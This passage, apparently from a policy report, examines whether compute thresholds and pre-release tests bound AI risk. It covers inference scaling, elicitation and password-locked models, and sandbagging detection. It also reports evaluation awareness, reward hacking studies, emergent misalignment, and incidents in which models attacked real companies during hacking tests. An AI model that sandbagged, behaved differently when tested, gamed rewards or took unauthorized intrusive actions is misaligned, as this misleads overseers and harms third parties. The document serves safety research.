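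Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the argument on newer data during a fellowship at MIRI. Ruiloba Portilla matched public test results from the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The four main benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the models used, and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

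The average score rose with the number of tokens and then flattened or fell. This happened for models from every half-year period, although newer models scored higher and could generally use more tokens before their scores peaked. When Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by training compute, those trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached a score of 70 percent with 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, while the post reports 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25. Replacing training compute on this test therefore takes somewhat less inference compute than the post concludes. The difference is smaller still in operations if parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as they do in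 the most compute-efficient training. The smaller model would then do about a third as much work per token and need only about 4.5 times as many operations to match the larger one.

| Estimate | Kind of task | Extra inference | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's rule of thumb | General | 10-fold | 5-fold |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Most abilities | 100- to 1,000-fold | about 100-fold |
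| Pistillo and Villalobos | Mathematics and coding | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla, corrected | Science questions | 14-fold, in tokens | about 10-fold |

The plateaus in this analysis are weaker evidence than they look, because each band contains different models. A flat curve shows that the models using the most tokens were not the best ones, but a particular model might still have improved with more tokens. The comparison by training compute also mixes models of different ages, so better methods in the newer models may explain part of the difference.

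A comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day, avoids some of these problems. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher on every benchmark in the comparison. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of using software tools, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that extra inference helps small models mainly on easier tasks. If so, a training cap would work best for the hardest abilities, where it matters most. But each gain was measured between only two reasoning-effort settings, low and high, so the results can't show where either model would plateau.

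Ruiloba Portilla also says that the analysis leaves out repeated sampling with a way to pick the best result, the method that produces the highest exchange rates. The evidence on Ord's second argument is indirect. Developers are building smaller models that are cheaper to run, and the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests fell by a median of 73-fold a year. These trends make training data cheaper to generate, but they don't show that anyone is repeating the cycle as AlphaGo Zero did.

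### A ceiling above the tested level

If returns do flatten, training compute still limits what a model can do, but that limit is higher than the performance testers measured. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, illustrates this: a model that succeeds at 5 percent of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens might succeed at 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. A developer with a capability threshold of 20 percent would conclude from the smaller test that the model was well below it.

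An operating envelope for a model therefore needs a stated inference budget, much as an aircraft's permitted load depends on its speed. The safety margin has to cover the gap between the tested budget and either the largest budget a user might pay for or the budget at which performance plateaus, whichever is smaller. The plateau can also move, because developers keep improving the software that helps a model use a large budget.

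Inference costs provide little protection against dangerous use. In AISI's tests, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Tasks that are expensive at first soon become more affordable. If costs fall 10-fold a year, the faster rate in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later. Regulators who relied on high prices to keep a dangerous use rare would therefore have to expect it to become more common as prices fell.

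### Does the plateau hold for long tasks?

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested this more directly by giving the same models larger inference budgets. They tested models released up to April 2026 on seven benchmarks. The models could summarize their earlier work when it grew too long for the context window, and could submit answers repeatedly. The researchers counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of its budget.

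| Benchmark | Largest budget (tokens) | Models still improving at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 10 million | 6 of 6 |
| Short hacking challenges | 50 million | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (32-step network attack) | 100 million | 3 of 5 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 0 of 6 |

One point per tenfold increase is a low threshold, and on some tests a larger budget helped little. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, added only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. In the network attack, two models stopped improving, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already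 completed most of the steps.

Feedback explains part of the pattern. A larger budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was correct, compared with 8.3 points when they were not. Attackers get this kind of feedback from the attempt itself, because a break-in either works or fails. Defenders may benefit less from a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more spending helped AI agents on offensive security challenges but did not meaningfully improve their results on a test of investigating attacks.

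Some of the gain from larger inference budgets comes from letting models finish bigger tasks, not from replacing training compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that bigger tasks take more tokens. A programmer who doesn't finish a 20-hour job in two hours may still be able to do it, and so may a model that runs out of tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses millions of tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and billions on tasks that take a week. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

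Testing a model with a small token budget can understate its ability. The best models could reliably do hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, which suggests that on long tasks, better training and more inference complement each other more than they replace each other. That would support a cap on training compute if the newer models were better only because they used more of it, but they also had better methods, which a cap doesn't restrict.

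When a model stops improving within one attempt, it may not have reached the limit of what it can do. Liu, Mang and colleagues (*When Agents Slow Down*, 2026) gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program faster. The systems included Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8. All four kept finding better solutions up to the largest budget, but more and more slowly.

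Liu and colleagues compared this with starting again from scratch many times and keeping the best result. Suppose one player makes n independent attempts and another makes m, all with the same model. The best of all the attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). In the Elo formula, that corresponds to a lead of

400 × log10(n/m),

or 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts. The agents at first improved faster than this and later slower. At that point it pays to start again. On one packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens finished 264 points ahead of one long session, and 355 ahead of ten short ones.

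The gain of 400 points continues indefinitely, but it measures only which solution is better, not by how much. A thousand attempts at a problem beyond the model's ability could produce only a slightly better failure. The experiment does show that an evaluator who sees performance level off in one long session has not found the best the model can do with the same number of tokens.

None of these studies traced a full curve of performance against inference compute for the GPT-6 models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games at maximum reasoning effort than at medium, so its performance had not leveled off at the medium setting. Its perfect record on AISI's hardest simulated network is less informative, because a test that a model always passes can't show where its performance would level off.

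### Proposals to limit or test inference

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting unusually heavy inference towards the training threshold. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 operations per request, and a developer that uses 10^15 has to add 2 orders of magnitude to the training total. The model then counts as 10^26 and crosses the European threshold. (They describe the increase in inference as 3 orders of magnitude, but it is 4.)

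The normal level in this example is too low to be useful. The 70-billion-parameter model needs more than 10^11 operations per token, so 10^15 operations are enough for only about 7,000 tokens, an ordinary amount of reasoning for a hard question. The rule would apply to almost any reasoning model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos add that regulators would have to watch hundreds of much smaller models because exchange rates are high in mathematics and coding. Ord notes that the same model would be above or below such a threshold depending on how somebody used it. He suggests instead a lower training threshold for models post-trained to use long inference, though he accepts that this would make the rules less clear.

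Another approach is to test models at the reasoning budgets people will use. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each request, run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. This would catch cases where developers test a model with a smaller budget than customers can use. But a per-request limit doesn't cap total inference compute, because one agent task can involve hundreds of requests and a customer can run many agents at once.

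Testing at large budgets is affordable for now. At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 hacking challenges would cost about $3,600. Raising the budget tenfold might bring that to $36,000, which is little for a company that spends tens of millions on training. Cost becomes an obstacle for tasks that take weeks and billions of tokens, and AISI is trying to forecast results on those tasks from cheaper runs.

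Testers also need a way to report results when scores keep rising with more inference compute, since there is then no plateau score to report, as METR (2026) points out. One alternative is to fix a score and report the lowest cost of reaching it. A safety framework could state how much it would cost to complete a dangerous task and update the figure as prices fall. Token counts alone would be a poor substitute for cost. In *DecompGym* (2026), which tested late-2026 models including GPT-6 Astra on designing algorithms, the models that used the most tokens were often not the ones that took the most time (a rank correlation of 0.47).

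Providers already have many of the tools they would need to limit inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The major providers count the tokens in every request and limit how many a customer can use. These controls work best when the provider cooperates and the user has limited skill and resources. A determined user could spread requests over many accounts. Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a powerful state running the model itself.

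They also depend on the model running on a provider's computers. Anyone can download an open model and run it without a token limit. At the speed assumed for training, the 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unmonitored could process 100 million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model in about 15 minutes. Real use would be slower, but even at a tenth of that speed it would take less than three hours. The developer of an open model can therefore account for heavy inference only before release, by testing at a large budget and leaving a margin for larger ones.

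## Whether tests show what a model can do and would do

Even with a large inference budget, a test result can be wrong for three reasons. Testers may use poor prompts or tools and fail to elicit an ability the model has. The model may sandbag, meaning that it underperforms on purpose. Or it may recognize the test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The first two errors hide capability, while the third distorts the evidence about propensity. These errors can give a model that is above a threshold a score below it, and testers cannot detect the error from the score alone. By contrast, when Anthropic's autonomy tests became saturated, the company could see that they no longer worked.

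### Weak elicitation

A capability test is supposed to give an upper bound on how well a model could do something dangerous. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that testers get this bound by standing in for the people who might misuse the model. If a hundred full-time contractors can't get dangerous help from it, a lone terrorist probably can't either. The bound weakens as outsiders' methods improve, so developers have to repeat the tests.

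Models that fail a test with minimal tools often pass with better ones, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes. To try to allow for this, OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testing with the highest settings, the best available software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The framework still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". To judge whether a model is below a capability threshold, the developer needs an upper limit on what the model can do, so it has to estimate how much its testers missed.

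### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Researchers can measure what testers miss by hiding a known ability in a model and asking the testers to find it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained capable models to perform at full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

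Fine-tuning on correct answers worked well, and training on one kind of problem often unlocked others. When the researchers had no correct answers but could grade the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often worked too. It did badly when the locked model's attempts were too poor to earn much reward, as in mathematics.

Two later studies used different models and methods. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, locked versions of a model with 70 billion parameters. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used no fine-tuning. They compared a locked model's activations (the intermediate values inside the network) when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, then set a few activations to the values they had when it answered honestly. This recovered at least 94 percent of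 the hidden performance in each of eleven models.

| Experiment | Correct examples needed | Where recovery failed or fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Often 1 for long answers, a few hundred for multiple choice | Poor examples; reinforcement learning from a very weak start |
| Taylor and colleagues | 1 | Prompting; training only on tasks the model already did honestly |
| Le and colleagues | 2 to 5 pairs of honest and underperforming answers | Models with an additional lock that disrupts the activations on every run |

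Le and colleagues also found that recovery could be abrupt. In one model, accuracy stayed low until they had moved the activations about 60 percent of the way to their honest values, then jumped. A tester who moved them less far would have missed the recovery, like the flight-test crew that shook a tail fin too gently to set off flutter.

One example may be enough, but it has to be a correct example of the right task. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples. This is now a practical concern in hacking, where a model may know attacks that no tester could demonstrate. Redwood Research adds that a model may do a task best by methods no person would use, so training it to imitate people could lower its score.

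Taylor and colleagues point out that a planted lock may also be easier to undo than underperformance that arises by itself. Researchers have since built tougher test models. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes some that resisted reinforcement learning but not fine-tuning on examples. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes others that withstood prompting and, in part, further training. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), fine-tuning on a few correct examples is still the most widely used method for undoing underperformance, and a strong one.

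### Deliberate underperformance

Some models underperform without a planted lock. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave ordinary questions to Kimi K2.6, an open model. In one condition, each question came with a note saying that it was part of a dangerous-capability test and that a high score would suggest the model could sabotage research. Kimi underperformed on 43 percent of the questions with the note and on none without it. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes underperformed strategically in adversarial tests, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

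The Kimi result suggests an easy precaution, which is for testers to ask the same questions with and without any sign of their purpose and treat a large difference in the answers as a warning. But this won't help if the model can infer the purpose from the questions themselves, as it might with questions about making a pathogen more infectious.

Detecting sandbagging is harder than undoing it. Taylor and colleagues, at AISI, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested detection in a game between two teams. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to classify each model as sandbagging or harmless. After spending up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, it classified one model correctly. When it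 was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training on one correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The reason for the rise hardly matters for a capability threshold, because the developer needs only the highest score, but it matters a great deal for propensity, since a model that hides its abilities has already shown a dangerous tendency. Basani, Tan and Li warn that audits based on fine-tuning may erase the deceptive behavior they are meant to measure and so appear to succeed.

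Redwood Research gives a reason to think sandbagging is hard to sustain. If a model underperforms on a few tasks, the gap between those scores and its others looks suspicious. If it underperforms on many, developers trying to improve it are likely to train it to stop. This argument is most reassuring for skills such as programming, where developers know roughly what score to expect. They have little idea how good a model should be at, say, fooling a monitor that reads its activations, so a low score would not look suspicious.

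### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure because different methods give different answers. Frontier models do well above chance when asked whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). But their written reasoning may show little sign of this awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and found that visible remarks about being tested were extremely rare. The paper calls this rate a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

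Larger models may be more aware that they are being tested, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reports that awareness rises predictably with size. It excludes the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes Qwen and finds no simple rise with size that holds across the model families studied.

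The cues models use to recognize a test also seem to change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models relied on the format of the prompt, while larger ones often reasoned about the situation. Testers can easily change a prompt's format, but it is much harder to invent a company, with staff, files and email, that a capable model believes is real.

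Anthropic's system cards have treated models' awareness of being tested as a problem since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That model recognized many of the company's alignment tests and then generally behaved "unusually well", according to the system card passage quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic found that as training progressed, the model remarked more often on being tested, and its internal signals marking a scenario as artificial grew stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

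A tester could discard every trial in which the model mentions a test, but Anthropic points out that this works only if the model mentions every test it recognizes. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic left out the full results of a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had shown clear awareness of being tested in all three kinds of scenario, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Claude Sonnet 5 system card reports significantly more remarks about testing than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behavior so far.

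Experiments have produced different results on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse harmful requests more often. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added such reasoning to open models and saw little effect on their answers. In another experiment, training models on documents about how tests are designed made them score as safer without any visible sign of awareness. The size of the error therefore depends on the model and the test, and a tester can't estimate it by counting how often the model mentions being tested.

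### A release that tests stopped and incidents they missed

Alignment tests can still find serious faults. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of its alignment test results. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in those tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI had also begun to require an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use models like Astra. Astra failed the tests whether or not it recognized them as tests, but its failure doesn't show how many other faults such tests miss.

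In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own hacking test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models broke into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had left the connection open.

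Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

Such events are easy to miss. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one of the six. Anthropic at first missed a seventh run, from January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

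At first Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have inferred the models' beliefs so confidently from only what they wrote. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the run, they were much more likely to recognize a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the truth clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

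Evaluation awareness can bias a test result in either direction. Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better if it thinks it is being tested, but in these incidents, the claim that everything was simulated served as a reason to behave worse. A tester who assumes that real behavior is always worse than test behavior could therefore be wrong too.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. In a later replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on a real network. Citing the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from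 "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by AISI in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### How wide a margin would have to be

A safety margin can allow for weak elicitation if the developer knows roughly how much its tests miss. In the earlier example, harm begins at a score of 60 and a fourfold step can add 16 points, so a developer could take that step from any score below 44. If better elicitation might reveal another 10 points, the limit falls to 34. A model that scored 40 would have seemed safe under the first limit, but its real score could be 50 and its successor's 66.

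The compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues collected, mostly above fivefold, give a rough idea of the size. A developer that tests a bare model and scales up fourfold before testing again would need a margin of

5 × 4 = 20-fold.

Anthropic's original sixfold buffer left only 1.5-fold for measurement error. A 20-fold margin would be burdensome because, at a ninefold gain per year, stronger safeguards would have to begin about 16 months before the model was expected to reach the dangerous level. A developer can justify a narrower margin by testing with fine-tuning, good tools and a large inference budget, because the model's score then already includes much of the fivefold gain. The developer would still need some margin for improvements that outsiders discover later.

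No practical margin is large enough to account for sandbagging. Le and colleagues trained one small model to underperform whenever it detected signs of a test, and its accuracy fell from 85 percent to 4 percent. A margin wide enough to cover that gap would mean treating nearly every model as dangerous. The experiments instead support fine-tuning the model on correct examples of the task being tested, then applying the ordinary margin to the new score.

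For propensity, the margin depends on how many tests the model takes for real use. If a model passes n independent tests without misbehaving, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of misbehavior in such situations is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300 failures a day in a million daily tasks. Now suppose the model recognizes a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the others count as evidence, and the bound becomes

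3 / (n × (1 − a)).

If the model recognizes 90 percent of the tests, the bound rises to 3 in 1,000, and at 99 percent it is 3 in 100. A developer could widen its margin to match if it knew this percentage, but the available measures of test awareness disagree too much to give a reliable figure.

More tests help only if they resemble the situations in which the model will act. Nobody can safely stage a real chance to overpower the model's overseers, but tests can also omit much more ordinary situations. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Passing any number of other tests would not have bounded what Mythos 5 did in that exercise.

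## Whether behavior changes gradually when capability does

A developer that knew exactly how its current model behaves would still have to predict how the next one will behave. Staged scaling relies on the assumption that a slightly more capable model behaves only slightly differently. Researchers have tested that assumption on a common fault, in which an AI system exploits a flaw in how its developers score it.

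Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, something easier to measure that usually rises with it. Reinforcement learning makes the system better at raising the proxy. If the system finds a way to raise the proxy while doing worse at the real goal, researchers call it reward hacking.

### When agents begin to exploit a flawed reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these simulations and tracked the true reward separately.

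In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The real goal was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for the cars' average speed. Agents with small networks merged the car, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but it made the average commute much longer, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

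Pan and colleagues mainly varied network size, over two to four orders of magnitude depending on the simulation. With five of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks did worse at the real goal, and in four of those cases the change was abrupt.

| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Effect on the true reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Abrupt fall |
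| Traffic | Speed instead of commute time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Abrupt fall |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Abrupt fall |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of the patient's costs | Fall with no abrupt shift |

They also gave agents longer training, finer control over their actions, or better observations. In the cases they report, these changes tended to lower the true reward too, so the problem was not limited to increases in network size.

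A likely reason for the abrupt change is that stopping the car is a different strategy from merging, not a more extreme version of it. An agent can improve gradually at merging, then switch to stopping once it finds that stopping earns more reward. The AI in the earlier example, which cooperates until its chance of seizing control passes 10 percent, switches strategies in the same way, although the traffic agent doesn't need a plan and isn't hiding anything.

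In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even among agents that exploited the flaw. A developer who checked only for this correlation would have accepted the proxy.

These networks were tiny by the standards of language models, and Pan and colleagues chose the flaws deliberately. They also trained a limited number of sizes, so a steep but continuous change between two of them would look like a jump. But a developer that scales up in steps would see the same apparent jump, because it also tests only at intervals.

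A developer can sometimes foresee such a switch without training a larger agent. In the traffic task, they could park the car on the ramp by hand and calculate the reward. If parking scores higher than merging, a more capable agent will probably discover it. This method works only for exploits someone has already thought of.

### Distance from a tested model

Reward hacking can also develop smoothly enough to forecast. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They could then select answers using a proxy and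 check how the gold model scored them.

One way to use a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one the proxy scores highest. As n grows, the returned answer is more likely to be one the proxy overrates.

Gao and colleagues measured how far this selection moves the system from the model they started with, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new system gives, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new system and its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of that quantity over the new system's answers, and it is zero if the two behave identically. For best-of-n sampling it is

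KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this gives 6.908 − 0.999 ≈ 5.9. The distance d is its square root, about 2.4. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward follows

R = d(a − bd),

where a is the initial gain per unit of distance and b describes how quickly exploitation of the proxy's errors eats into it. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The next table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.2, which put the peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples.

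| Samples (n) | KL divergence | Distance (d) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

True reward declines slowly past the peak, so a developer that slightly overshoots it loses little reward. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found the formula's predictions accurate. NASA looked for the same kind of agreement between forecast and measurement before it flew the X-59 faster.

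They also found some continuity across model sizes, though they compared only two. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and exploited the proxy about as much.

For reinforcement learning, the curve has a slightly different form, d(a − b ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this form also fits methods that train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments of which answer was better in place of the gold model.

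In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although the plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Their theory implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely use grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Since ln 600 is 6.4 and ln 300,000 is 12.6, 500 times as much data would support only about twice the divergence. The experiments used no human preferences and trained no language model on the proxies' scores, so the rule still needs testing in practice.

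### Is distance a better limit than compute?

Distance has advantages over training compute as a coordinate for an operating envelope. It measures changes in behavior directly, including changes that compute limits miss. Best-of-1,000 sampling, for example, needs no training but moves a system by 5.9. In these experiments, distance also predicted true reward well beyond the range the researchers had used to choose the formula.

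But the predictions hold only within a given method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, and a tiny, well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially.

A calculation shows how weak the guarantee is. Suppose that, on a certain prompt, the starting model does something dangerous once in a million answers. With best-of-1,000 sampling, the chance that even one of the 1,000 answers is dangerous is at most 1 in 1,000, so the selected answer cannot be dangerous more often than that. Another method could produce a system at the same KL divergence that does the dangerous thing with probability p, as long as

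p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 5.9,

where q is one in a million. The largest p that satisfies this is about 0.48. Two systems at the same distance from a tested model could therefore behave dangerously once in a thousand answers and almost half the time.

The divergence is also an average over prompts. If a model's behavior changes completely on one prompt in a million and stays the same on the rest, the average barely changes. The password-locked models in the previous section could therefore pass a check based on this average if none of the test prompts contained the password.

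Pan and colleagues tried something close to a distance limit. They built detectors to flag agents whose actions differed most from those of a trusted agent with acceptable behavior. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad agent as more different from the trusted agent than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing gives 50 percent. The best detector for each task scored between 71 and 89 percent, but every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, so a developer facing a new flaw would not know which one to trust.

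A distance limit is therefore most useful as a warning, when the distance is large, that a developer's old test results may no longer apply. A small distance is weak evidence that they still do.

### Small changes in training

Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

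*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and the score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty raised the honesty score above its original level, but at least 20.8 percent of the answers were still misaligned.

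Fine-tuning of this kind needs very little compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters, training on 10 million tokens, a generous amount for a narrow collection of examples, would take

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

That is less than a twenty-thousandth of the 10^23 FLOP that the MIRI draft treaty would allow for post-training, and far below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring would begin. A limit low enough to apply to it would also apply to ordinary fine-tuning by almost anyone.

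Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) began to explain the effect in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by comparing a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shift on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the shift on unrelated test prompts, which suggests that fine-tuning changes something the model uses in both. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong example of the model learning the narrow task without the broad damage.

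The damage from narrow fine-tuning is uneven, so a fine-tuned model may answer some questions badly and others well. Zhang and colleagues could predict this pattern from the model's activations on the test questions before the fine-tuning. A developer might use such a method to decide which behaviors to retest first, but it would still have to retest, as Anthropic expected to do with nearly every newly fine-tuned model.

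### Rare behavior at large scale

Even if a model doesn't change, its behavior can also move outside the tested range as more people use it. A developer may test a few thousand prompts before release, and the public may send billions in a day. The 3/n bound in the previous section depends only on the number of clean tests, not on how close the model came to failing them.

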